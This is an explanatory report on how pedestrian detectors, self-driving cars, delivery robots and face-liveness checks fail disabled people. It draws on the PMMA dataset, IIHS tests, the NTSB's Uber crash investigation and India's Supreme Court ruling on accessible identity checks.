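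Developers can also create examples. In *X-World*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021) built a simulated environment containing pedestrians with various mobility aids, because fleets of real cars rarely record such people. A simulator can produce as many wheelchair users as a developer wants, in any light and at any distance, without photographing anybody. But a detector may learn the look of the simulation, so Zhang and colleagues added a test set of real pedestrians with disabilities.

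Ohn-Bar, a member of the team, later reported in *Towards Robust and Perceptual Inclusive Mobile Robots* (2023) that leading perception models failed on people with mobility aids. The team had also opened a public competition, in which the best score for canes at the time was 8 per cent.

### PMMA and the cane user

The most detailed results come from Montreal, where Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (*PMMA*, 2026) filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a university car park, using a camera on a four-metre pole. They labelled more than 28,000 images with nine classes of pedestrian. They then took seven detectors already trained on a large general collection of photographs and trained them further on about 22,000 of the labelled images. The table gives AP on the test images for the three best detectors and seven of the classes. This version of AP averages over several standards of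 overlap, some much stricter than the common standard of one half, so the scores are lower than they would be under that standard alone.

| Class | YOLOX | Faster R-CNN | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user and pusher, as one group | 74.4 | 74.0 | 72.0 |
| Lone wheelchair user | 72.2 | 62.2 | 69.5 |
| Person resting with a walker | 53.9 | 48.6 | 45.6 |
| Pedestrian without an aid | 44.1 | 36.5 | 39.7 |
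| Person walking with a walker | 34.4 | 52.2 | 23.8 |
| Person pushing an empty wheelchair | 27.3 | 44.2 | 40.5 |
| Cane user | 8.8 | 8.7 | 14.0 |

All three detectors did better on lone wheelchair users than on people with no aid, and very badly on cane users. Liu and colleagues found that the detectors often confused cane users with pedestrians who had no aid, probably because a cane is so thin. The low scores therefore don't mean that the detectors missed nine cane users in ten.

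Suppose a detector draws an accurate box around a man with a cane and labels it "pedestrian". The scoring counts two errors, a missed cane user and a false detection of a pedestrian. This lowers the scores for both classes, which may also help explain the mediocre scores for people without aids. But the detector did find the man, and a car that brakes for any kind of person would still brake for him.

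The video tracking tests support this reading. On one recording, YOLOX with ByteTrack had a detection accuracy of 4 per cent for cane users, 34 per cent for pedestrians without aids, and 69 per cent for all nine classes together. An average of the separate classes could hardly be so high, which suggests the combined score ignores labels and the software found most of the people. The software also produced about 12,100 boxes labelled as cane users when there were only 7,770 to find, so it must have given that label to many other people.

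The wrong label does matter when a system treats classes differently. Ni, Kühnel and Jiang (2025), in *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction*, designed a traffic light that gives people more time to cross if a heat-sensing camera recognises their mobility aid. Wheelchair users and people with walking sticks get up to 6 extra seconds, and people with a blind person's cane get up to 8 and a louder sound signal. If the camera detects the person but not the cane, they get neither the extra time nor the louder signal.

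Ni and colleagues' detector reached an AP of 89.1 over 12 classes, which included several mobility aids, people with luggage or dogs, and cars. This is much higher than any figure in PMMA, but the two are hard to compare. Ni and colleagues trained and tested on video from fixed cameras at an intersection, so the test images may closely resemble the training images. An average over 12 classes can also be high when one class scores poorly. Still, the result suggests that a detector can avoid low scores for thin aids when it is trained on many examples from the place where it will be used.

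### Students in borrowed wheelchairs

The people in PMMA were graduate students acting out scenes. None of them needed a mobility aid, and they swapped aids during each session. This probably affects the scores for canes and wheelchairs in opposite directions.

When the same student walks past with and without a cane, the cane may be the only difference between the two pictures. Someone who relies on a cane may lean on it, hold the other arm differently or take shorter steps, and a detector could learn these signs. Real cane users might therefore be easier to recognise than an AP of 8.8 suggests. But they also vary more than a group of students does, and some hardly use the cane, which could make them harder to recognise.

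The design probably made recognising wheelchair users too easy. The students used three wheelchairs, and all the filming took place in one car park on one day. One of the three recordings supplied both training and test images. A detector could do well by learning what those three chairs look like against that tarmac. Actual wheelchair users have chairs fitted to their bodies, sit in many positions and carry bags, oxygen or children. The experiment is good evidence that detectors can learn to recognise a wheelchair user from many examples and that a large aid is easier to recognise than a thin one, but it is weak evidence for how often detectors would succeed in a street.

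Models can also recognise some types of wheelchair less reliably than others. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) trained four models on 4,362 pictures and tested whether they could tell manual from powered wheelchairs in 194 new ones. The best model recognised 95 per cent of the manual chairs and 84 per cent of the powered ones, and the weakest recognised 80 and 61 per cent. All four models did worse on powered chairs, though the size of the difference is uncertain because the test included only 47 of them.

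This test is meant to help an automated vehicle prepare for a passenger, for example by choosing the right boarding procedure. It does not measure whether the vehicle notices a person in a powered chair on the road. Even people who study wheelchairs can disagree about what a picture shows. Ahmed and colleagues had to discard 75 PMMA pictures because their annotators considered the wheelchairs powered, whereas PMMA describes its lone wheelchair users as self-propelled.

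### Reflective clothing and complete cars

All the tests so far scored software on images. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tests whether a complete car stops. In a study published in January 2025, it drove three 2023 models towards an adult-sized dummy crossing their path in the dark. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, identifies the cars as a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. The dummy's outfits included black clothes and a reflective jacket over black trousers.

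The cars travelled at 25 miles per hour (40 km/h), with no street lighting or one of two levels of light on the crossing. Zino reports in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* that the CR-V hit the dummy in 84 per cent of runs and the CX-5 in 88 per cent, while the Forester avoided it in all but one. These percentages cover every outfit and lighting level, so they do not measure the effect of reflective clothing. But the CR-V and the CX-5 did not slow at all when the dummy wore some clothing with reflective material, which people wear at night to make drivers notice them.

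The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's standard night-time test, in which the adult and child dummies both wear black shirts and blue trousers. A car can therefore do well with the standard dummy but badly with a person in other ordinary clothes. AAA, the American motoring organisation, likewise uses a figure in standard non-reflective clothing as the baseline in its emergency braking tests.

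The standard dummies also represent only people on foot. IIHS ratings are advice to car buyers, not law, so finding out whether government tests in the United States or Europe use a dummy in a wheelchair would require reading each regulation. Manufacturers have a strong reason to tune their cars for the dummies that official tests specify. If all of those dummies stand upright, a car could pass without its maker ever checking how it responds to a seated person.

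### From research detectors to cars on the road

A research detector's miss rate is not the rate at which a car will hit people. Brandão points out that many self-driving vehicles also carry lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and that a moving car's camera captures the same pedestrian in many successive images. A pedestrian missed at 60 metres may be easy to detect at 30. Carmakers' own detectors may also be much better than ALFNet or PRNet.

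Extra images do not always enable a car to detect a pedestrian, however. The CR-V and the CX-5 were complete cars with all their usual sensors and software, and they had the whole approach to detect the dummy. Lidar may help, but Brandão warns that lidar data can be biased too.

Results from research detectors can help testers decide which people to include in tests of real cars. All eight detectors in the study by Li and colleagues missed children more often than adults, despite their different designs, so other camera systems may well share the weakness. The evidence about mobility aids is less direct. A high score after special training shows that a detector can learn to recognize people who use them, but most detectors get no such training, and some are trained on class lists that omit wheelchair users, such as the list for the nuScenes detection task.

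None of these studies ran unmodified detectors at a realistic threshold on street images of many actual mobility-aid users and compared the miss rates with those for people on foot at the same distance and in the same light. Zhang and colleagues came closest with their real-world test set. In such a comparison, any box around the person should count as a success, whether it is labeled "pedestrian", "wheelchair" or "cane user".

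The more important missing test would use cars that people can buy. It would repeat the IIHS procedure with a standing dummy and with dummies in manual and powered wheelchairs, behind a walker and holding a cane, all in the same clothes. Some of the seated dummies should recline or travel backwards. If a car hit the standing dummy in 10 per cent of runs and a seated one in 40 per cent, only about 32 runs with each would be needed to detect the difference four times out of five.

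## Crash investigations and reports from the street

Without controlled tests of complete cars and seated dummies, evidence about real vehicles has to come from crash investigations, personal accounts and accident statistics. In the most thoroughly documented case, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked across a road in Tempe, Arizona, pushing a bicycle, shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018. The car was a Volvo fitted with a driving system that Uber was developing, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to intervene if the system failed.

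The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the system's recorded data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the car's approach at about 44 miles per hour (71 km/h).

| Seconds before impact | Label given to Herzberg | Predicted path |
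|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and directly in its path |

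### Why each new label erased her movement

The system tracked Herzberg for the 5.6 seconds before the car hit her. It could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", but it never labelled her as a pedestrian.

The label mattered because the system used it to predict where an object would go. The system assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, so it treated the object as stationary. The system also used an object's tracking history, meaning its previous positions. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the system stopped using that history and started again whenever the label changed.

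Herzberg was walking across the lanes. At an ordinary pace of 1.4 metres per second, she would have moved about 4 metres between the first detection and 2.7 seconds before impact, which is enough to reveal her direction. But the system discarded the record of her movement each time it changed her label. Keeping a single label, even a wrong one, would have preserved that record. Whenever a label lasted long enough to build up a little new history, the system predicted that she would travel along the next lane, parallel to the car.

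Even if the system had labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted her path, because it assigned no goal to pedestrians who were away from a crossing. It could predict that such a pedestrian would cross the road only from movement it observed while it kept the pedestrian label. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers, and gave this as the reason the system never labelled Herzberg correctly. That explanation seems incomplete, because the design rules it describes govern how the system predicts a pedestrian's path rather than how it chooses a label. The bicycle may also have contributed to the misclassification. Whittaker and colleagues asked whether the system would also have misclassified people on scooters and in wheelchairs, which the investigation did not test.

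Uber's system was designed with the typical-case assumption that pedestrians cross at crossings, rather than learning it from labelled pictures. By the night of the crash, Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the company had not removed the assumption. The same assumption could affect a wheelchair user who has to cross elsewhere, for example because the kerb at the official crossing has no ramp. The system could also lose her tracking history if it kept switching her label between "bicycle" and "other".

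### The brakes and the operator

A correct prediction would have left time for an ordinary stop. Uber limited the system's braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. Based on the recorded speeds, it was about 48 metres from Herzberg 2.5 seconds before impact, when the system predicted that she would stay in the next lane.

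The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It relied on the operator to act in the meantime. The car covered about 19 of the 22 metres during the pause. The system then sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, because it was designed to brake hard only if doing so could prevent a collision. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h).

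Uber's system disabled Volvo's own emergency braking because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. However, the simulations assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at about the top speed at which Volvo's system was designed to handle pedestrians.

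The operator spent about five of the last six seconds looking down towards where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. It listed Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

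The labelling failure is the part of the crash that is relevant to unusual pedestrians, because it depended on how the pedestrian appeared to the sensors and where she was walking. The disabled brakes and the distracted operator would have endangered anyone in the road.

Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, removed the one-second pause, and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. In Uber's own simulation, a later version labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. But Uber was rerunning a case it already knew, so this is weak evidence of how the new version would handle other unusual pedestrians.

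### The wheelchair that moves backwards

A better-known example in writing about disability and self-driving cars began as a prediction by Jutta Treviranus, the Canadian design scholar whose informal test Whittaker and colleagues cited in 2019. *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* (Treviranus, 2017) describes a friend called Adam, who has cerebral palsy and propels his wheelchair backwards with his feet. He moves faster than most pedestrians, cranes his neck to see behind him and sometimes appears to follow an erratic path. At junctions, well-meaning strangers may grab his chair, turn it round and push him back onto the pavement.

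Treviranus doubted that machines would understand Adam any better, because developers often remove outliers from their data to find the dominant pattern. She did not describe a test of a driving system, but she announced a competition that autumn that would put learning systems through secret tests with unusual cases.

The example came up in October 2018 at a workshop on fairness for disabled people. *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, Basson and colleagues, 2019) reports that a participant described a friend who moves backwards in a wheelchair. Treviranus co-wrote the paper, but it doesn't mention a test.

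The first account of a test appears to be Treviranus's essay *Sidewalk Toronto and Why Smarter Is Not Better*, dated 30 October 2018, which Whittaker and colleagues quote at length. The friend in this version is a woman, who may be a different person or Adam with identifying details changed. Treviranus showed a recording of her to several models designed to guide self-driving vehicles, and "they all chose to run her over". Treviranus was told that the models were still too immature to recognise people in wheelchairs. When she returned to test improved models, they ran her friend over "with greater confidence".

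Treviranus could "only presume" that this happened because the improved models had learned how wheelchairs usually move and predicted that this one would go the other way. That is plausible, since a neural network can be very confident about an input unlike its training data. If she was right, the improved models recognised the wheelchair but predicted the wrong movement, much as Uber's system did when it labelled Herzberg a bicycle.

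The account leaves out most of what a reader would need to check it. Treviranus did not name the models, and it is unclear how many times she ran them or what "confidence" measured. The account also includes no comparison with the same woman rolling forwards, so readers cannot tell whether the models hit her because of her direction of travel.

If the account is accurate, an unpublished test like this can support the claim that some early models failed on one recording. It also justifies a proper experiment that films the same person and chair moving forwards and backwards at the same speed. It cannot establish how often cars on the road make this mistake, and it is too weak to support the conclusion that Whittaker and colleagues partly based on it, that more data cannot solve the problem.

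### From an anecdote to "studies"

Later writers made the claim stronger without adding measurements. Moura (2022), in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, a brief for the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund, an American advocacy organisation, fairly calls the test "anecdotal evidence". But Treviranus tested several models, and the brief describes only one system, which "failed to recognize her as a person". The brief also omits Treviranus's guess about the direction of travel. Nonprofit Quarterly quotes this passage to support a general statement that self-driving cars do not always recognise disabled people as people.

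By 2026 the anecdote was being cited as research. *In the blind spot of AI-based mobility* (Ibrahimi, Masso and colleagues, 2026) states that "studies have revealed" that self-driving systems often struggle to recognise wheelchair users. Its only source for this is the workshop report by Whittaker and colleagues, which contains the anecdote and some reasoning about missing data but no measurements of its own.

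Moura's wider argument, which does not depend on the test, is that detection failures result from developers' decisions and that nobody is inherently harder to identify. This goes too far, because a thin cane or a small child gives a camera less visual information. Developers still decide whether to collect more examples, add a sensor or accept the errors, and Moura is more convincing on the question of who oversees those decisions. Moura proposes that outside experts and disabled people audit the algorithms, and that crash tests use dummies that represent disabled people. The burden of proof should not fall on the people the cars harm. Moura also thinks simulated data should not replace better data about real disabled people.

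The brief also covers what a car should do when it cannot avoid hitting someone. A program that estimated each person's chance of survival could disadvantage disabled people, and so could one that followed majority opinion about whom to save.

In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission raised a similar concern about training while drawing up a legal framework for self-driving vehicles. According to Disability Rights UK, it warned that systems might not have learned to deal with "the full variety of wheelchairs and mobility scooters". This warning, too, described a possible failure rather than a test result.

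### Braking for anything solid

An engineer might reply that labels hardly matter if a car avoids every solid obstacle. Lidar and radar can measure an object's distance without identifying it, so such a car would not need to recognize a wheelchair to avoid hitting one.

Uber's system briefly did something like this. When it labelled Herzberg "other" 1.5 seconds before impact, she was already partly in the car's lane, and the system planned a path around her to the right. But the plan treated her as stationary when she was walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later the path was no longer possible.

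To avoid a moving obstacle, software must predict its path, but it doesn't necessarily have to label it. It can measure how the object has been moving and extend that movement in a straight line. This would have shown Herzberg crossing the road. It would also correctly predict the path of someone steadily rolling backwards in a wheelchair, which a rule based on typical wheelchairs might get wrong. For people who move in unusual ways, measured movement may be a safer guide than a label's assumptions about behaviour. The engineer's reply is therefore partly right, and Uber moved towards this approach when it decided to keep an object's tracking history after its label changes.

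Labels matter more before a person starts to move. A woman in a wheelchair at the kerb and a litter bin are both stationary objects beside the lane, but only the woman might enter it. A car that recognises her can slow down early. If it waits until she is in its path, it needs about 13 metres to stop from 30 miles per hour, even if it brakes hard immediately. Labels also help a car ignore harmless things such as drifting plastic bags. A car that braked for everything would produce the false alarms that led Uber to add its one-second pause.

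Real cars do not reliably avoid everything solid. The Honda and the Mazda failed to slow for a dummy in reflective clothing, even though it was a solid object in front of them. In Volvo's simulation, the system classified Herzberg as a pedestrian before it braked, so its success is not evidence that a car can brake for an object without first classifying it.

A person may also be outside the area covered by a system that looks for obstacles ahead. The Autopian reports that a driverless taxi run by Cruise dragged an injured woman underneath it for 20 feet (6 metres), and that Cruise then lost its licence to operate in California. As far as is known, the 2023 crash did not involve a wheelchair user, but someone lying under a car is also far from the usual picture of a pedestrian.

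### When the robot stops

A robot can cause harm by stopping for an obstacle on a pavement. The National Center on Disability and Journalism carries a first-person account by a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair. While crossing a busy four-lane street, she found a knee-high delivery robot stopped on the dropped kerb she needed to get out of the road. A person on foot could have stepped up onto the pavement beside it.

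A similar dispute arose in California in 2025. On 12 September, Mark Chaney, a therapist with cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter through West Hollywood when he met a delivery robot that he described as "acting erratically". His video shows the two colliding, according to Fox Business' *Man with cerebral palsy films delivery robot colliding with mobility scooter*. The robot's operator, Serve Robotics, said in Inside Edition's *Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash* (2025) that the robot had tried to give way and then stopped completely. Chaney said that it had repeatedly cut him off.

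Both descriptions could be true. A robot that moves aside and stops has given way to someone who can step around it, but someone on a scooter needs a wider gap and room to turn. The robot might have recognised Chaney as a person and still applied a rule that suits people on foot. Neither side's account shows what the robot's software registered.

Many viewers blamed Chaney. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) quotes popular comments accusing him of hitting the robot on purpose or of wanting a payout. Chaney said he had not made the video to sue anyone and only wanted to travel through a public space "safely and unimpeded". Reactions like this may discourage other people from reporting similar incidents.

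Delivery robots have also injured people who were not using mobility aids. The Chicago Tribune (2026) reports that a 33-year-old man needed stitches after tripping over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus. Serve said he had walked away with no visible marks, but it later processed a claim for him. A New Jersey cyclist sued after a collision with a delivery robot broke his shoulder and injured his head, according to News 12's *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot 'hit-and-run'* (2026).

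These reports cannot show whether wheelchair and scooter users face a higher risk from robots than other people do. Measuring that risk would require a count of encounters as well as collisions, and news outlets are more likely to cover incidents that somebody filmed. The reports do show that a robot can trap a wheelchair user in the road without touching her, a fault that a count of collisions would miss.

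### Wheelchair users and human drivers

Human drivers also kill wheelchair users, so a fair judgement of self-driving cars has to start from that existing risk. Kraemer and Benton (2015), of Georgetown University, studied it in *Disparities in Road Crash Mortality among Pedestrians Using Wheelchairs in the USA*, published in BMJ Open. They used capture–recapture, which compares incomplete lists of the same events to estimate how many are missing from every list. They estimated that wheelchair users were about a third more likely than other pedestrians to die in a road crash. In more than 75 per cent of the fatal crashes, they found no record that the driver had tried to avoid the collision.

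The missing manoeuvres fit the disability scholar Karen Nakamura's complaint, quoted by Whittaker and colleagues, that drivers run over wheelchair users and then say they did not even see them. But a driver may also see someone too late to react, or the police may not learn what the driver did. The figure alone does not show that drivers overlook wheelchair users more often than people on foot. The higher death rate also reflects where and how often people travel and how well their bodies withstand an impact.

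There is some experimental evidence that people pay less attention to wheelchair users. Ibrahimi and colleagues tracked where 1,272 participants looked in scenarios involving self-driving cars, and found that they consistently paid less attention to people with reduced mobility than to other groups. Looking at scenarios on a screen is very different from watching the road, so this is at most weak evidence about drivers. It may be better evidence about the people who design and label such scenarios, since the researchers report similar results in a laboratory test with data science experts.

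If human drivers often fail to notice wheelchair users, even an imperfect automated car might be safer for them. But automation might also make the roads safer for everyone except wheelchair users. Suppose that cars kill 3 in every 100,000 other pedestrians and 4 in every 100,000 wheelchair users, and that automation halves the first figure but leaves the second unchanged. Total deaths would fall sharply, but wheelchair users would go from being 1.3 times as likely to be killed as other pedestrians to 2.7 times as likely. The Law Commission warned, in the consultation that Disability Rights UK describes, that people may not accept a lower overall risk if they think it is unfairly distributed. To detect such a change, investigators would have to record in every crash report whether the pedestrian was using a mobility aid.

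## Face, voice and identity checks

When a banking app rejects someone's face, there may be no record that she tried to open an account, whereas a fatal crash leads to an investigation. Evidence about face checks therefore comes mostly from a small survey, a court case and laboratory tests of people whose faces the software can already process.

### Four chances to refuse someone

An online bank typically asks a new customer to photograph an identity document and then point the camera at her own face. A detector has to find a face in the picture. The software then judges image quality, including whether the face fits an on-screen frame and whether both eyes are open. Next, it runs a liveness check. *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers* (Che, 2026) distinguishes active checks, which ask for a movement such as a blink, a smile or a turn of the head, from passive ones, which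 analyse depth, skin texture or how light from the screen reflects off the face. The software compares the live image with the portrait in the document only after these steps.

One-to-one matching compares a person's face with a single stored one. Some airport gates instead search for a traveller's face among many stored ones. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Comply to Fly?* reports that American airports use both methods.

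A customer has to pass every stage, so the overall pass rate is the product of the pass rates at each stage. The figures below are invented and compare most customers with people whose faces are paralysed on one side.

| Stage | Most customers who pass | Customers with facial paralysis who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a face | 99.9% | 98% |
| Image quality | 99% | 85% |
| Liveness | 99% | 60% |
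| Matching | 99% | 99% |
| All four | 97% | 49% |

A company could truthfully advertise that its matching works equally well for both groups, although half of the second group never reaches it. Biometrics researchers use a formula that includes the missing people:

$$\text{false rejections} = F + (1 - F) \times M$$

Here $F$ is the share of real users who fail before matching, and $M$ is the share of the remaining users whom the matching software wrongly rejects. In the example, $F$ is 50 per cent and $M$ is 1 per cent, so the system rejects about 51 per cent of customers with facial paralysis. Brown (2026) writes in *A biometric system can be accurate and still fail an accessibility test* that accuracy does not help people who cannot provide a usable sample or recover on their own after a failure.

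The best-known accuracy tests come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs companies' matching software on stored photographs. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that gaps between demographic groups remained in the latest results. Because the tests use stored photographs, they cannot include people whose phones never accepted a picture.

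Average clearance times can hide the same people. According to Che, Singapore's immigration authority says that the average time to clear passport control at Changi Airport fell from 25 seconds to 10. If one traveller in a thousand had to wait ten minutes for an officer, the average would rise by only 0.6 seconds. *Report Calls for a Reset as Facial Recognition Transforms Border Crossings*, published in 2020 by the Canadian internet law clinic CIPPIC, similarly argued that claims about faster borders often left out how well the gates could process travellers.

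### Refusing real people and accepting fakes

Without a liveness check, a fraudster could open an account by holding a stolen photograph up to the camera. The check scores each attempt for signs of a live human and rejects those below a threshold. A higher threshold stops more fakes but also rejects more real people.

Suppose a bank receives a million applications, of which 1,000 are fake. At a lenient threshold, its identity check stops 950 fakes and refuses 0.2 per cent of the real applicants. At a stricter threshold, it stops 990 fakes and refuses 1 per cent of the real applicants. The stricter threshold therefore stops 40 more fakes but refuses about 8,000 more real people, or about 200 for each additional fake stopped. If people with facial paralysis tend to get lower scores, they will make up a disproportionate share of those 8,000.

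Whether the stricter threshold is worthwhile depends on what the bank offers people who fail. Someone who failed because of bad lighting will probably pass on a second attempt, but someone who cannot blink will fail a blink test every time. A short video call with staff would make the refusal much less serious. The call needs safeguards too, because fraudsters will use whichever route is easiest.

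Banks have reason to be strict because fraud can cost them money, while the harm from a wrongful refusal falls mostly on the applicant. The Supreme Court of India added to this pressure in October 2026 by saying that financial institutions should compensate victims when fraud results from a failure of due diligence, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Calls for Banks to Compensate Digital Fraud Victims for Losses* (2026).

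Phone owners can sometimes set the balance between accessibility and security themselves. Che describes two settings in Apple's Face ID, one for people who cannot move their heads in a circle during set-up and another that drops the requirement to look at the screen with open eyes. The second removes a safeguard, but the phone's owner bears that risk and may reasonably accept it. A bank is unlikely to give customers the same choice because it shares the risk.

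A bank can also change the test instead of the threshold. Blinking is weak evidence of a live person, because a recorded or computer-generated face can also blink. A check that excludes some real people and stops few determined fraudsters is a poor choice at any threshold.

### Sixty people with facial differences

In late 2024 Face Equality International, a campaign group, asked people with facial differences how well face recognition worked for them. Its report, *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community*, covers 60 usable responses, 54 of them complete. The group recruited people through its social media channels and those of members and activists. Respondents lived in eight countries, mostly the United Kingdom and the United States, and their conditions included burns, birthmarks, facial paralysis and reconstruction after cancer. For 77 per cent, the condition made their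 face look asymmetric, and 58 per cent said it affected how their face moved or showed emotion.

The table gives percentages of the respondents who had tried each technology. The remaining respondents mostly said that it "usually" worked.

| Technology | Never works | Occasionally | Sometimes | Always works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport e-gates | 12 | 23 | 23 | 27 |
| Banking and other secure apps | 14 | 4 | 29 | 21 |
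| Photo-sorting apps | 4 | 11 | 43 | 25 |
| Unlocking a phone | 8 | 14 | 16 | 19 |

Of those who had tried e-gates, 58 per cent found that they worked only sometimes, occasionally or never (the sum of the first three columns). Face Equality International ranks the technologies by this total, which makes photo apps look about as bad as e-gates. If "sometimes" is left out, e-gates are much worse, at 35 per cent against 15 per cent for photo apps.

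The 58 per cent is a rough figure. The group does not say how many people had tried e-gates, and the percentages are as consistent with 26 people as with 60. People who had struggled with the technology may also have been more likely to answer. The survey had no comparison group, and e-gates sometimes refuse people with typical faces too. It is good evidence that these failures happen to people with many different conditions, but not of how often they happen to people with facial differences in general.

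The comments help show at which step the checks failed. One person with a small, receding jaw could not set up face unlock on a Google Pixel 9 because the phone kept asking them to raise their chin. Passport photo booths told others to open an eye that was already as open as it could be. These systems seem to have rejected the images for quality, before any matching. Someone else could not open a bank account because the app "would not approve that I was human". A person with a job offer could not upload identification for a background check because the apps did not accept their face as real.

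Each of these is a single report, and respondents often could not tell whether their face or an ordinary technical fault had caused the problem. The group noticed that people whose faces move unusually seemed to have more trouble, which would fit a failure at the liveness stage, but it cautions that it cannot confirm this from the data.

An unusual appearance can make matching easier or harder. One respondent found that a photo app sorted their pictures more accurately than other people's, probably because of a birthmark. Another respondent's app sorted their photos as if they showed about five people. A distinctive feature helps matching if it is stable, but software may have trouble matching a face that changes as it heals or with different expressions.

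### The right not to blink

In July 2023 Pragya Prasun, an acid attack survivor, went to an ICICI Bank branch to open an account. According to NDTV's *She Could Not Blink For Bank KYC*, she could not complete the identity check because the staff insisted that she blink. KYC, or "know your customer", rules require banks to verify who their customers are. Prasun and other survivors with severe eye injuries petitioned the Supreme Court of India. Some of them had also been unable to buy a SIM card.

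The court heard their case together with that of Amar Jain, who is blind. Jain's lawyers described checks that required customers to centre their face without spoken guidance, read out a code flashed on the screen or enter a password within 30 seconds. Jain also asked the court to change a rule that allowed banks to reject an applicant if someone else was prompting them, since a blind customer may need that help.

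The regulators replied that they had never made blinking compulsory. As Justice Mahadevan (2025) records in *Pragya Prasun & Ors. versus Union of India & Ors*, the Reserve Bank of India, which regulates banks, said that staff could establish liveness on a video call by varying their questions. The securities regulator listed nodding and facial expressions among its alternatives. Yet the bank's staff had treated a blink as essential. The official rule required a "live photograph", but in practice one convenient way of meeting it had become the only way. This typical-case assumption, that every customer can blink, took effect without being written into law.

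Removing older paper-based checks had made the problem worse. In December 2023 the telecommunications department ordered phone companies to stop using them from the start of 2024. After Prasun complained in February, the department allowed them again for disabled customers and some other exceptional cases.

On 30 April 2025, the court held that India's disability law of 2016 gave the petitioners a right to accessible checks and reasonable accommodation. It also reasoned that people now need digital services to obtain work, health care and government benefits, so the constitutional right to life and liberty includes a right to digital access. Under the ruling, the state has a constitutional duty to make digital services accessible.

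The judgment contains 20 directions. The Reserve Bank must tell firms to offer ways of proving liveness other than blinking. Regulators must make firms accept thumbprints, and the telecommunications department must keep paper-based checks available. Firms must also undergo regular accessibility audits and include blind people when testing new apps. A human officer must be able to overrule the software when accessibility problems lead to a rejection.

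The order for human review may prove the most useful, because it covers people whose difficulties no designer expected. The testing requirement is narrower, since it names blind people but not people with facial differences, although the latter brought the first petition. Another direction requires authorities to record each customer's type and percentage of disability. This could help banks provide the right service and count the people they refuse, but it also makes customers disclose sensitive information.

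The ruling does not directly help everyone biometric checks exclude. Simte (2025), in *Access Denied?*, points to older people whose irises no longer scan properly and manual labourers whose fingerprints have worn away. Some have lost access to food rations, pensions or wages, but the law may not class them as disabled.

### From the judgment to the app

On 14 August 2025 the Reserve Bank of India ordered all the firms it regulates to follow the judgment (*Compliance with Hon'ble Supreme Court Order dated April 30, 2025*, 2025). It also amended its identity-check rules to include this sentence: "The liveness check shall not result in exclusion of person with special needs" (Reserve Bank of India, 2025). The sentence follows a passage about video calls run by trained officials (Saraf and Partners, 2025). Taxscan's *RBI Amends KYC Directions, Includes Accessibility Safeguards and Aadhaar Face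 Authentication* adds that officials may not reject any application without proper consideration and must record their reasons.

Other regulators followed. AMLEGALS's *Inclusive Digital Compliance* describes a September 2025 circular that requires securities firms to carry out accessibility audits and report the results. In December 2025 the National Housing Bank, which supervises housing lenders, drew their attention to national accessibility standards in *Compliance with IS 17802 (Part I & Part II) standards* (2025). In January 2026 it told them to comply with the new identity-check rules in *Implementation of Accessibility related instructions* (2026).

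The rules have changed, but this is not evidence that apps now accept more people. The Reserve Bank's new sentence requires banks to achieve a result, which they can only check by comparing refusal rates for different groups. None of the court's 20 directions requires firms to publish these rates.

### One rejection rate for everyone

Che reports that Dynamic Liveness, a product from the British company iProov, earned a face-verification certificate in 2024 from FIDO, an industry alliance that sets sign-in standards. In laboratory tests, the product wrongly rejected real people 0.14 per cent of the time. The certificate has no separate figure for people with facial differences.

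Even with an average this low, the rate in a small group could be high. Face Equality International cites an estimate that 72 million people have a facial difference, which is about 0.9 per cent of the world's population. If the test volunteers included the same share, and the product rejected 10 per cent of their attempts and 0.05 per cent of everyone else's, the overall rate would be 0.14 per cent. If no volunteers had a facial difference, the test could not measure the rate for people who do. A panel of 300 that matched the world's population would include only two or three of them.

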